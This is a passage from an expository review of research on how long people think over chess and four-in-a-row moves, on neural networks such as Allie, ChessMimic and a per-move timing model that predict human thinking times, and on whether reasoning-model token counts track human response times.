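These averages come from millions of moves, and the link is much weaker for individual moves. Russek and his colleagues also ranked each player's moves within a game by thinking time and by benefit. The correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Most of the variation in a player's thinking times within a game is therefore not explained by benefit.

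The correlation was somewhat larger for stronger players, even when the researchers replaced the engine's depth-1 choice with that of a program trained to imitate lower-rated players. They made this check because a strong player's first idea might resemble the engine's depth-1 choice more closely than a beginner's does, which could have produced the difference. Stronger players therefore seem to be better at judging when to think.

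### What a player could know beforehand

The benefit can only be calculated from the result of the deep search, but a player who already had that result would not need to think. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit, which treats the result as uncertain. For each of the engine's five highest-rated moves at depth 1, they assumed that the player's belief about the move's true value follows a bell curve centred on its depth-1 value, with a standard deviation equal to the size of the gap between its depth-1 and depth-15 values. The expected benefit is the average gain from switching to whichever move turns out best.

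Suppose only two moves are worth considering. Move A has a 55% chance of winning at depth 1 and move B has 50%. At depth 15, A rises to 61% and B falls to 42%. A is the better move at both depths, so the benefit of computation is 0. But before searching deeper, the player knows only the depth-1 values, and that A's could easily be wrong by 6 points and B's by 8. Given that, B has a 31% chance of turning out better, and the expected benefit of computation is about 2 points. If the values were likely to be wrong by less than 1 point each, B would almost never overtake A, and the player could move at once.

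The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. It also predicted thinking times among positions where the actual benefit was 0, as with moves A and B. However, the refinement still relies on the deep search, since a player could not know the exact gap between the two values.

Thinking also uses up time, and players with less time left are less likely to win from an equally good position. The researchers found that this drop in the chance of winning grew faster than the time used, so using 40 seconds lowered that chance by more than twice as much as using 20. A player who weighed this loss against the benefit of thinking would think longer when the benefit was larger, but each further increase in the benefit would add less time. Players' actual thinking times followed this pattern. Other explanations would also fit it, such as the old finding that response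 times rise with the logarithm of the number of options, but the loss from using time can also explain why players take longer in slower time controls.

Players' thinking times only partly matched the calculated policy. A player who followed that policy would speed up as the clock ran down, but real players were slowest when they had a moderate amount of time left. They also took longer in slow time controls, even when the position, the benefit of thinking about it and the time remaining were comparable. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn a typical time for each kind of position in each time control. The mismatch may be better evidence about the process than the match is, because many processes could produce roughly sensible timing, but fewer would produce these particular errors.

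The researchers' theory belongs to the top of Marr's levels, which describes what is worth computing and why. They make no claim about how players judge whether to keep thinking. One player might start to calculate and stop when the results no longer change much. Another might have learned to think longer about positions with an exposed king, without estimating anything else. The second player would resemble the estimator that guessed how long a multiplication takes from the number of digits. Both players could show the same link between thinking time and its benefit.

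### Why slower moves are often worse

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, found that professional players' slow moves were worse than their fast ones, although one might expect the reverse if players think longer when it helps. They analysed more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 tournament games between professionals, leaving out each player's first 15 moves because professionals often play them from memory. They compared each player's moves within a single game and counted a move as good if it was the engine's first choice.

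Some positions are harder than others, so the researchers held constant the player's remaining time, the number of positions the engine had to search to reach a fixed depth, and the gap in value between the best and second-best moves. Slower moves were still worse. In classical games, where each player has at least two hours, a move that took an extra minute was 1.8 percentage points less likely to be the best one. In blitz games, where players typically have three minutes plus two seconds a move, a move that took an extra ten seconds was about 9 points less likely to be the best. When the researchers sorted the moves into ten groups by speed, quality fell steadily from the fastest group to the slowest, so a few obvious, quick moves do not explain the result.

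A player who chooses when to stop thinking can produce this pattern even if thinking always helps. For example, only half of a player's positions might be of a familiar type, although the engine rates them all as equally difficult.

| Type of position | Finds best move after 10 s | Finds best move after 60 s | When the player stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 82% | 10 s |
| Unfamiliar | 40% | 55% | 60 s |

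The player stops early in familiar positions, where another 50 seconds would add little, and keeps thinking in the others. The fast moves are right 80% of the time and the slow ones 55%, a difference of 25 points at the same measured difficulty. But the extra thought raised the success rate of the slow moves by 15 points. If the player had to move after 10 seconds every time, the overall success rate would fall from 67.5% to 60%.

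Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) give much the same explanation in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, an earlier study of about 80,000 of these moves. They treat the choice of a move as a problem of when to stop gathering information. More thought improves a decision, but players stop early when they understand a position quickly or when their calculations give a clear answer, and they tend to get those decisions right. A drift-diffusion model whose drift varies from trial to trial produces slow errors for the same reason.

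Their data also suggest that the engine does not capture all the difficulty players experience. Players found the best move more often when a program trained to imitate human moves, and using no search, also came close to it. The link between slow moves and bad ones remained after controlling for this, so either the program also fails to capture some of the difficulty or something else contributes to the link.

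LMU's announcement of the study, *Complex decisions* (2026), is subtitled "The faster the better" and quotes Sunde as saying that, at equal measurable difficulty, "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions". This is a reasonable prediction about a player who takes a long time over a move, but the study is poor grounds for advising players to think faster, because it did not change how long anyone thought.

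### The same position with more time

Comparing play from the same position in games of different speeds can help show whether thinking improves moves. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, found two positions that each occurred more than 12,000 times in Lichess games. In one, the depth-1 and depth-15 searches chose the same move, so the benefit of computation was 0. In the other, the benefit was about 0.15.

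In both positions, players thought longer in slower games, but the increase was much steeper in the position where computation was useful. Players with more time chose better moves only in that position, and the improvement levelled off after the fastest time controls. Weaker players gained the most, since stronger players already played well with little time. Because the positions stayed the same, differences in difficulty between positions cannot explain these results. But the study covers only two positions, and Lichess players choose their own time control, so those who play slow games may differ from those who play fast ones.

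Greg Howard's *A Check for Rational Inattention* (2023) deals with this last problem by comparing moves by the same player. It tests a common assumption in economics, that people make mistakes because their attention is limited but divide it in the best possible way. A chess player who did this would stop thinking about a move when another second would improve it only as much as that second would help later in the game.

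Howard used Lichess games from April 2017, with time limits from 15 seconds to 15 minutes. He first estimated a player's chance of winning from the engine's evaluation and the time on both clocks. From this he calculated how much the chance of winning falls when a player has one second less. To estimate the benefit of thinking longer, he matched each move with one that the same player made at the same point in a game with a different time limit, from a position with a similar evaluation. If a player spends two seconds longer in the slower game and this raises the chance of winning by 0.4 percentage points, the benefit is 0.2 points per second. If having one second less on the clock lowers the chance by 0.4 points, the player should have moved sooner.

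In games of 30 seconds, one minute and five minutes, the benefit of the last seconds of thought was only about half their cost. Howard's data also suggest that the benefit of an extra second falls roughly with the square of the time spent. Players would have to divide their thinking time by the square root of 2 to double that benefit and match the cost, so they were spending about 40% too long. Howard describes this as a rough calculation, and the result for five-minute games is no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons he made.

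The strongest players showed no detectable error in any time control. The weakest players in the fastest games did worst, with a cost three to six times the benefit. This agrees with Russek's finding that strong players time their thinking better, although Howard cannot say whether skill or practice is responsible, because strong players also play far more games. Howard also sorted the moves by time remaining and found that players on average thought too long once their clocks were low. Lichess warns players who are low on time with a beep and a change in the clock's colour. After the warning, they moved faster and made somewhat larger mistakes, as expected if they had been spending too much time on each move.

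By "too long," Howard means that players would have gained more by saving the time for later moves, not that the extra time made the current move worse. When he used differences between time limits to isolate the effect of extra time, he found that it improved players' moves. He also shows that simply comparing fast and slow moves gives a biased result, because players take longer over harder moves. Sunde and his colleagues reduced this bias by controlling for difficulty, but only as far as they could measure it.

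### Fitting the moves and testing the times

None of these chess studies includes a model of how a person searches for a move, and researchers have found it hard to build one that predicts individual chess players well. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is quick to learn but has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) later had 27 language models play it.

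The researchers' model of a player scores a position quickly by counting features, such as three pieces in a row with an empty square beside them, and giving each a weight. It then improves this score by looking ahead. Suppose Black has two promising moves, scored 2.3 and 1.8. The model first considers White's replies to the 2.3 move, which lead to scores of 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White would choose the reply that is worst for Black, so the first move's score drops to 0.3. The second move now looks better, so the model examines it next. The model ignores moves that look much worse than the best one, adds random noise to its scores, and sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do.

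Forty people played against each other without a time limit. The researchers fitted the model's settings, such as the feature weights and the size of the search, to each person's moves. The model then predicted 40.8% of the moves left out of the fitting, compared with 5% for a random choice among 20 empty squares. Even a good model would fall short of 100%, because people do not always make the same move in the same position. In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) trained neural networks on a very large set of games to estimate how well any model could do. Van Opheusden and his colleagues also compared their model with 22 alternatives, including versions with parts removed, and found that models without look-ahead search did not predict people's moves well.

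The team then tested the model on response times and eye movements. They added a rule that ends the search when further steps are unlikely to change the decision, and used the resulting tree of possible moves to predict how long the person would take. The correlation between predicted and observed times averaged 0.351 across the 40 players. In a second experiment, ten people played against a computer while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The squares the model visited in its search resembled the squares the person looked at, with an average correlation of 0.535.

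This design is stronger than fitting a model to response times directly, because any sufficiently flexible model can match the times it trains on, whether or not it searches. Here the settings came from people's moves, and the fitting did not favour a search that grew when people slowed down or that visited the squares they looked at, so the model could have failed both tests.

The correlation with response times is still modest, at 0.351, and accounts for about 12% of the variation. A model without search might do as well if it recognised positions with several equally good moves. The eye movements are harder to explain without search, because the model had to match the particular squares players looked at. Players might look at the squares around existing pieces without planning, but the researchers report that lines of play up to seven moves deep contributed to the match. The response-time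 test also depended partly on added assumptions, since the moves alone cannot determine how certain a player has to be before stopping.

That uncertainty affects the estimate of how far ahead people plan. The fitted model looks four to six moves ahead, which is more than players report and more than earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that the noise in the model builds up along each line of play, so it plans the later moves only loosely. The original model also often keeps searching after its decision has settled, and the estimates are lower with the stopping rule. How far ahead people plan probably also depends on their experience. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* represents experts with a version of the model that searches about five moves deep, and contrasts it with a faster, shallower model of people who are new to a game.

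The estimates are more useful for comparisons. When 30 people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move, their estimated depth increased with the time allowed, as expected if it reflects how much they calculated. They did not play better with more time, however. In the fitted model, this is because they overlooked more features at the longest limit, which offset the benefit of deeper search.

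In another experiment, 30 people played five sessions over several days. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their Elo ratings rose by about 90 points in total. They also played faster in the later sessions, so response times alone might have suggested that they were planning less as they improved.

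## How do chess models predict human thinking time, and how well?

Researchers modelling four-in-a-row built a program that searches through moves, and used the size of its search to predict how long a person would take. Chess researchers have mostly trained networks on recorded games to predict thinking times directly, without specifying what the networks should compute along the way. Much of this work builds on Maia, a 2020 network that predicts which move a human player of a given strength will make, even when that move is bad.

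### One number for each position

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) introduces Allie, a program designed to choose moves, pause and resign as people do. Allie is a transformer with 355 million weights, trained on 91 million blitz games that people played on Lichess in 2022. It processes a game much as a language model processes a text, with moves in place of words. Its input is the two players' ratings and the time control, followed by every move so far. The moves determine the position, so Allie needs no separate description of the board. It does not receive the players' clocks or the times they took over earlier moves.

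In one forward pass, Allie predicts the probability of each possible next move, how many seconds the player will take, and who will win. The paper's example is a 3+2 game between players rated 1753 and 1830, after two moves by White and one by Black. Allie predicts that Black will take 2.34 seconds to push a pawn from a7 to a6 and that White will win.

The thinking-time output is a single linear layer, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the last transformer layer. This sum cannot compare moves or follow a line of play. The transformer layers must already produce different numbers for a position that takes people 20 seconds and one that takes them two if the first is to get a longer predicted time. Those layers also supply the predictions of the move and the winner, and training adjusts them for all three tasks at once, so the time prediction can draw on anything the network computes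 to predict moves.

Zhang and colleagues tested Allie on games it had not trained on and found a correlation of 0.697 between its predicted thinking times and the players' actual times. They excluded the first five moves of each game and all moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, leaving 884,049 positions. Allie would probably do worse on moves made in time trouble, because players then move fast in almost any position and Allie's input doesn't include the clock.

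A player's moves sometimes hint at how much time the player has left. In one endgame, Allie gave Black a 75% chance of winning although White had an extra queen. White had blundered a rook several moves earlier, and Zhang and colleagues think Allie inferred from the moves that White was short of time. The same inference could also help Allie predict fast moves.

Allie's predictions rise steadily with the time people took, but they tend to be too short. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the large number of quick moves. Players make most blitz moves in under five seconds, so a short prediction is the best guess when the network is uncertain. Allie's training also penalised squared errors, which favours predicting the average time for positions that the network cannot tell apart, as with the children's sums. That average is too short for the longest thoughts and too long for the quickest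 moves.

The choice of test positions may also contribute. Allie's training games included hurried moves made in time trouble, which lower its averages. The test excluded these moves, so its players had more time on average than those in the training games.

Allie also played on Lichess, where several people complained that it sometimes thought for a long time when only one move was reasonable. The averaging described above can also produce this error, if the network fails to distinguish such positions from similar ones that need thought. One player, rated 1998, found it odd that Allie took a few seconds to capture a rook. The player wrote that a person would have planned the capture as part of the previous move and taken the rook at once. A player who works out a three-move combination does most of the thinking before the first move, so the time spent on the second and third is a poor measure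 of how hard those positions are.

Another opponent thought Allie moved fast and took its time at the right moments. These comments are weaker evidence than the correlation, because all the players knew they were facing a program. According to *Play against @AllieTheChessBot, yet another human-like chess bot*, the post that invited them to try it, the program also changed its configuration after every game, so the comments concern several versions.

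### A lower score with the clock in view

*ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) reports a much lower correlation for a model that does receive the players' clocks. It has separate networks for predicting moves, thinking times and game results. Each network has eight layers and about 9 million weights, and Johnson trained a separate set of the three networks for each of 14 rating bands. The thinking-time network receives the board, the last 12 moves by either side, the player's rating, the time left on both clocks and the increment.

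The network outputs a probability for each of 30 ranges of thinking time. The first ranges are one second wide and run up to 27 seconds, which covers about 86% of blitz moves. The later ones are wider, and the last covers everything from 40 seconds up. The network excludes ranges that exceed the player's remaining time. To get a single prediction, Johnson multiplies the average time in each range by that range's probability and adds the results.

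On 89,299 positions, with the same exclusions as in Allie's test, the correlation with human times was 0.41 and the average error was 4.10 seconds. Allie's correlation is higher, although this model receives the clock and Allie's paper lists only the ratings, the time control and the moves as input. Johnson, unlike the paper, describes Allie's input as including clock readings, which would easily explain the difference if correct.

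Johnson rejects the amount of training data as an explanation, since most of the rating bands had tens of millions of games, and proposes two others. One is how training penalises errors. Suppose a player took 20 seconds, and one network predicts 19 with 100% probability while another predicts 2 with 100% probability. Under Allie's squared error, the penalties are 1 and 324. ChessMimic's training compares the probability the network gave each time range with what happened, so both networks get the same maximum penalty for putting all their probability on the wrong range. Because a near miss is penalised as much as a large one, training does less to teach the network to separate long thoughts from short ones.

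When Johnson ranked the positions by predicted and by actual time, the correlation between the rankings was 0.50, compared with 0.41 for the times themselves. This also fits the explanation, because ranking reduces the influence of a few very long thoughts, where ChessMimic should do worst. After training, Johnson also tried adjusting the probabilities to match how often each range occurs and recalculating the typical time for each range. Neither change raised the correlation, and the second lowered it slightly. The main problem was therefore that ChessMimic predicted too similar a spread of times for different positions, not that its overall proportions of fast and slow moves were wrong.

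A perfectly trained network would not have this problem. If ChessMimic's probabilities were exactly right for every position, their average would be the average time, which is also the prediction that minimizes squared error. The two kinds of training lead to different predictions only because real networks have limited size and training, and the kind of training influences which errors remain.

Johnson's other explanation is that Allie learned from players of all ratings, while each ChessMimic network was trained on only a 100-point band and could not learn how time use varies with rating. This seems less convincing, because each network can learn the typical times of its own band, so the 14 networks together should reproduce the differences between bands. The correlations within single bands, from 0.38 to 0.46, are also about as high as the correlation across all bands, which suggests that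 differences between bands matter little.

Johnson's explanations do not cover some other differences. Allie has about 40 times as many weights as one ChessMimic network and receives the whole game instead of the last 12 moves. Zhang and colleagues found that versions of Allie with 124 million and 774 million weights predicted times about as well as the standard one, but ChessMimic's 9 million might still be too few. The test positions also came from different years, and Johnson chose one position from each game whereas the Allie team used whole games. A correlation depends on how much the times vary in the positions tested, so the gap between the two results comes partly from the choice of positions. Running both models on the same positions would show how much of it comes from the models.

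### A time for every candidate move

Allie and ChessMimic predict one thinking time for each position, whichever move the player chooses. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, predict a separate time for each legal move. For example, a player who recaptures a piece has probably moved at once, while one who sacrifices a queen in the same position has probably calculated first.

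Dziwniel and Lu's network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as one item in a sequence. Four more items encode the time control, the time left to each player, and how long the players took over the last eight moves. The main version has about 23 million weights. They trained it on 1.8 billion Lichess positions and tested it on about 1.5 million from games in May 2026, later than any in the training data.

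To predict thinking times, the network first gives the position a score for each second from 0 to 120, counting longer times as 120. For each candidate move, it then adjusts these scores once for the square the piece leaves and once for the square it goes to. It converts the results into probabilities. If players usually recapture on d5 quickly, the adjustment for d5 can shorten the predicted time whichever piece recaptures. A single forward pass produces the times for every legal move. Because the network predicts probabilities rather than only an average, it can represent a position in which some players move in 2 seconds and others in 15.

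When Dziwniel and Lu looked up the predicted time for the move the player actually made, the average error was 2.33 seconds. This isn't a forecast like Allie's, because it depends on knowing the player's move. To make a forecast, they averaged the predicted times for the possible moves, weighting each by the probability the network gave that move. If a recapture has a 90% chance and would take 1.5 seconds, and the only alternative would take 9, the forecast is 2.25 seconds. These forecasts had an average error of 2.43 seconds, so knowing the move reduced the error by only 0.1 seconds.

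Without any adjustments for moves, the error rose to 3.75 seconds. This probably exaggerates how much the adjustments matter, because the network had learned to rely on them before they were removed. A network trained without them would have learned to put more into its scores for the position. People who played against Allie complained about long pauses when only one move was reasonable, and Dziwniel and Lu attribute this to predicting one time for the whole position. But a network that predicts one time per position could also learn that players move quickly in such positions.

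The researchers also trained an otherwise identical network that received no information about time. Its average error was 3.45 seconds. The table compares the two networks with people, grouped by how much of their starting time the players had left. Errors are in brackets.

| Time left | Average human time | Network with time information | Twin without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 4.5 s | 4.3 s (2.55) | 5.2 s (3.59) |
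| 20–50% | 4.5 s | 4.3 s (2.33) | 5.5 s (3.55) |
| 5–20% | 2.4 s | 2.5 s (1.23) | 4.2 s (2.63) |
| Less than 5% | 1.2 s | 1.3 s (0.63) | 3.1 s (2.14) |

When players were almost out of time, they took 1.2 seconds per move and the twin predicted 3.1, because it could not distinguish these positions from similar ones in which the player had minutes left. The network with time information predicted the average almost exactly in every row, but its typical error was about half the average human time. Much of its advantage therefore comes from predicting how fast people are playing in general, and it is less accurate about which individual moves will take longer.

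The twin's predictions are too long in every row, including those with plenty of time left. One likely reason is that the training data had equal numbers of positions from very fast, blitz and slower "rapid" games, while only 13% of the test positions came from rapid games. Without the time control as an input, a network's predictions will reflect the slower mix it was trained on. Some of the twin's extra error therefore comes from missing the time control, and some from missing the clock and the recent pace. Allie receives the time control, so this problem should affect it less.

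These errors cannot be compared with ChessMimic's 4.10 seconds because the test sets differ. Johnson tested only blitz moves by players with at least 30 seconds left. Dziwniel and Lu took more than a third of their test positions from very fast games and kept moves made in time trouble. Short thinking times leave less room for large errors. Lichess also records clocks only to the nearest second, which makes the times least precise for the fastest moves.

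### The same board with another clock

The clock affects which moves people choose and how long they take. But players who are short of time also tend to be in different positions from players who have plenty, for instance because they are later in the game. A network could therefore seem to respond to the clock while responding only to the board. Dziwniel and Lu tested for this by keeping the board fixed and changing the time information.

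The researchers took 183,426 positions in which the player was in time trouble, sampled moves from the network's own probabilities, and evaluated them with Stockfish. In the positions with the least time left, people blundered 11.6% of the time, and the network blundered 11.4% of the time when given the true clock. When they kept the same boards but changed the time inputs to indicate that the player had plenty of time and had been playing at a comfortable pace, the network's rate fell to 9.0%. The twin network without time information blundered 9.5% of the time.

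The board was the same in both conditions, so the change in the blunder rate must come from the information about time. The test changed the remaining time and the recent pace together, so it does not show which mattered more. Johnson tested ChessMimic's move network by changing only the clock of the player to move. Across 2,800 positions, cutting that clock from 120 seconds to one second raised the expected loss per move, as judged by Stockfish, from 88 to 116 hundredths of a pawn. The loss rose in every rating band, although the network's top-ranked move changed in only 16–21% of positions.

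In both cases the network plays worse when its input clock shows less time, even though its forward pass always does the same amount of computation. People short of time blunder more because they have less time to check a move, whereas the network blunders more because the players in its training games did so in similar positions with similar clocks. The 9.0% can't be compared with a human figure, because nobody knows how often the same players would have blundered on the same boards with more time.

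To predict moves in rapid games, *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) gives a network the time control and the remaining time as fractions of the starting time. Adding this information raised the share of moves it predicted correctly by 2.38 percentage points overall, and by at least 2 points in every rating group. This is evidence that the clock influences which move people choose, but Otter does not predict thinking times.

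Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, let users steer a chess network with written descriptions, such as the rating of the player it should imitate. They trained a second version further to predict, among other things, how long the player will take over a move. Its descriptions can include the time left and how long the previous move took. In the results they highlight for this version, it predicted moves and resignations better than Allie when it had this extra information. Those results do not show how well it predicts thinking times.

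### More search where people think longer

Zhang and colleagues also used Allie's predicted times to decide how much look-ahead search the program should do. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated rollouts. In each rollout, the program follows a promising line of moves from the current position, guided by Allie's move probabilities. It then uses Allie's prediction of the winner to evaluate the position at the end of the line, and updates the scores of the moves that led there.

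Strong engines of this type examine tens of thousands of positions or more before every move. Allie searches much less and varies the amount. The number of rollouts is

N = c × t, rounded down,

where t is the predicted thinking time in seconds and c is a constant that makes the average 50. If the average predicted time were 4 seconds, c would be 12.5. A move that people make in about a second would then get 12 rollouts, and one that takes them 12 seconds would get 150. In an ordinary search of this kind, more rollouts allow the final choice to drift further from the moves that people usually play. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the method so that the pull towards human moves stays equally strong however many rollouts there are.

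Search hardly changed how often Allie's favourite move matched the human one. Across all ratings, the share was 55.7% without search and 55.9% with it, and the gain came from games rated 2300 and above. A version that used 50 rollouts for every move also matched 55.9% of moves, so varying the amount of search by position did not add to the small improvement, which seems to come from searching at all.

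Varying the search did help Allie match its opponents' strength. On Lichess, 2,412 people played 7,483 games against Maia and four versions of Allie. Zhang and colleagues grouped opponents by rating and measured the gap between each program's playing strength and its opponents' average rating, with zero meaning a perfect match.

| Version of Allie | Average gap | Largest gap | Playing strength against opponents around 2500 |
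|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 127 | 351 | 2136 |
| 50 rollouts for every move | 80 | 166 | 2318 |
| Rollouts in proportion to predicted time | 49 | 95 | 2528 |

A gap of 49 points means the stronger side can expect to score about 57% instead of 50%. Without search, Allie matched weaker players fairly well but scored only 11.1% against players rated above 2400. Both forms of search reduced this weakness, and the one that varied the search removed it.

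The differences between the two forms of search are less certain than those between search and no search. If the games were spread evenly over five programs and eight rating groups, each combination had fewer than 190 games, and chance alone would typically shift the strength estimated from them by 20 to 25 points. That is small compared with the 392 points between the first and third versions against opponents rated around 2500, but not negligible compared with a 31-point difference in the average gap.

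Extra search in the positions where people think longest might help because search is most useful there. Russek and colleagues found that people think longer when further calculation improves their move, although the link is weak for single moves. Zhang and colleagues tested a version with the same average number of rollouts, but not one that shuffled the predicted times among the positions. Shuffling would show whether matching search to human thinking time matters, or whether occasional long searches help in any position.

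Allie's search fits the definition of deliberation because it compares possible moves and its length varies with the position. But Allie predicts the thinking time before the search begins, in one forward pass of fixed length, so the correlation of 0.697 would be the same if Allie never searched. A person's thinking time depends on when they decide to stop. A player who sees after two seconds that every alternative loses can move at once. If the forward pass has predicted 12 seconds, Allie will complete all 150 rollouts in the example above even if the first ten make the best move clear. The four-in-a-row model is closer to how people think because it has a stopping rule.

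### Pauses without thinking

A program can pause for longer than it searches. Zhang and colleagues limited search by the number of rollouts so that the amount would not depend on the computer's speed. A fast machine might therefore finish well before a person would have moved. ChessMimic does no search. On an ordinary processor, its move network takes about 7 thousandths of a second and its thinking-time network about 6. In common positions, it looks up a move that people have played there, which takes about 8 millionths of a second. Johnson intends the predicted time as an artificial delay. If the network predicts 12 seconds, the program can choose its move almost immediately and then wait.

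An opponent with a stopwatch would record 12 seconds for that move and perhaps one second for an easy recapture. A psychologist who did not know about the delay could run the usual experiments on the program. Making a position harder would lengthen the program's pause if the change slows people down and the network had learned that it does. If two difficulties had additive effects on people's times, they might have additive effects on the program's pauses too. Using the additive-factors method, the psychologist would then conclude that the program works in two successive steps, when the steps belonged to the people whose times the network had learned to predict.

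A program that always waited for the average predicted time would be less convincing, because people sometimes reply instantly and sometimes think for a long time. ChessMimic's probabilities would let a program draw a different delay each time, so a position with an average of 6 seconds might get 2 seconds in one game and 15 in the next. Dziwniel and Lu's method would also let the delay depend on the move, so that the program paused before a sacrifice but not before a recapture. They warn that a program without access to the clock would pause too long when both players are short of time, which would make it easy to recognise. They have compared their predictions only with recorded games, so it is not yet known whether opponents would mistake such pauses for a person's.

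## Does the length of a language model's reasoning track human response times?

Allie and ChessMimic learned from recorded human thinking times, so their outputs were bound to resemble those times to some extent. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Developers train them by rewarding correct answers, without using data on how long people took. If a reasoning model still writes more on problems that people solve slowly, the match cannot come from training on human response times.

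The amount of computation also varies with the problem, unlike in Allie's network. A model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning runs ten times as many forward passes as one that writes 200.

### Seven tasks

The best-known study is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025). It compares the number of reasoning tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote with people's average response times on the same problems. The published version covers seven tasks, up from four kinds of reasoning in the first version: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, ordering items from statements about pairs of them, judging everyday causes, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The problem sets ranged from 20 logic problems to 400 ARC puzzles.

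*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) reports within-task correlations between tokens and human time ranging from 0.34 to 0.89, which correspond to about 12% and 79% of the variation between problems. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the average as 0.57. It also reports a correlation of 0.97 between the seven tasks' average times and average token counts. That correlation is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven points, and the tasks differ so much that any measure that separates short sums from ARC puzzles would probably correlate highly with human time.

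### The length of the text

People take longer to answer longer questions partly because they have more to read. A model may also write more in response to a longer question, for instance because it repeats the details. Token counts and response times would then rise together even if nothing else linked them.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, measured how large this effect can be. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for some facts. Each of 120 people read the beginning and end of 40 short stories and chose between two accounts of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the story ends, "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, and the worse one is that he jumped up in front of everyone. The two explanations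 never differed in length by more than one word, but whole items ran from 19 to 70 words. Across the 160 items, item length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with response time.

A partial correlation removes the part of a relationship that runs through a third quantity. If x is the number of reasoning tokens, y is human time and z is the length of the text, it is

r(xy, without z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

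Suppose the number of reasoning tokens a model uses correlates at 0.6 with the length of the text. Given Arthur's correlation of 0.67 between text length and human response time, token counts and response times would correlate at 0.40 even if the model's reasoning had no other link to people's. A raw correlation of 0.50 would fall to a partial correlation of 0.17 after controlling for text length.

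Arthur tested seven reasoning models and DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning training and was prompted to think step by step. The middle column gives the partial correlation when each model answered once and always chose its most probable next token. The last column averages several runs in which three of the models chose tokens partly at random.

| Model | One run | Average of many runs |
|---|---|---|
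| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 | |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 | |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 | |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning training) | 0.20 | |

Some of the match therefore remains after accounting for length. The best single run explains about 30% of the rest of the variation in response time, and the worst reasoning model explains about 5%. Arthur argues that abduction is a strong test because you can't tell a problem's difficulty from its form, whereas a model could learn which types of syllogism are hard and write more about them without searching for an answer. But the stories could still contain other cues to difficulty, such as an unfamiliar setting. DeepSeek-V3 did almost as well as some of the reasoning models, and the difference between it and DeepSeek-R1 was not statistically reliable. Reasoning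 training may strengthen the match, but with 160 items Arthur could not show that it does.

### Averages over people and runs

Davidson's experiment deliberately varied the difficulty while keeping the length of the text roughly constant. 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that more clearly broke a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the same pairs. The choice is easy if only one post contains a racist slur, but harder if both contain the same slur, because a person then has to consider other things, such as the topic or the replies.

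People took about 31% longer when the slurs were identical, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more tokens. Davidson set the difficulty in advance, so these increases are better evidence than a correlation across whatever problems happen to be slow. Summaries of Gemini's reasoning also mentioned replies and "like" counts more often when the slurs were identical. Many of these choices have no correct answer, so the models cannot simply have learned this pattern from tasks on which developers reward correct answers. Davidson accepts that they may have learned in general to write more about close comparisons.

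For individual decisions, token counts and human response times correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged all the decisions with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Without the identical pairs, the averaged correlation was 0.72 to 0.88.

Noise alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose the combination of slurs accounts for 4% of the variation in individual human times and 64% of the variation in a model's token counts, and the rest is unrelated noise. Single decisions would correlate at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, even if people and the model ranked the combinations identically. Davidson had about 27,000 decisions across 28 combinations, or nearly a thousand per combination if evenly spread. Averaging the decisions for each combination would remove almost all the noise and raise the correlation to about 0.99.

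The low correlation means that a model's token count poorly predicts how long a particular person will take on a particular pair, but the high one means that people and models tend to slow down on the same kinds of pair. Most studies of reasoning tokens report correlations with average response times. Those averages may combine people who use different methods, as they did for Siegler's young children.

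Averaging matters for models too. Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B 25 times on every item, and averaging the runs raised its partial correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, as high as that of a much larger model run once. A single trace is a noisy measurement of how much a model tends to write about a problem, so differences between models in single-run studies may partly reflect how much each model's reasoning length varies between runs.

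### Difficulty of every kind

Even after controlling for text length, a problem can be hard because it has many steps, uses rare words or has no clear answer. Any measure that varies with general difficulty will correlate with response times.

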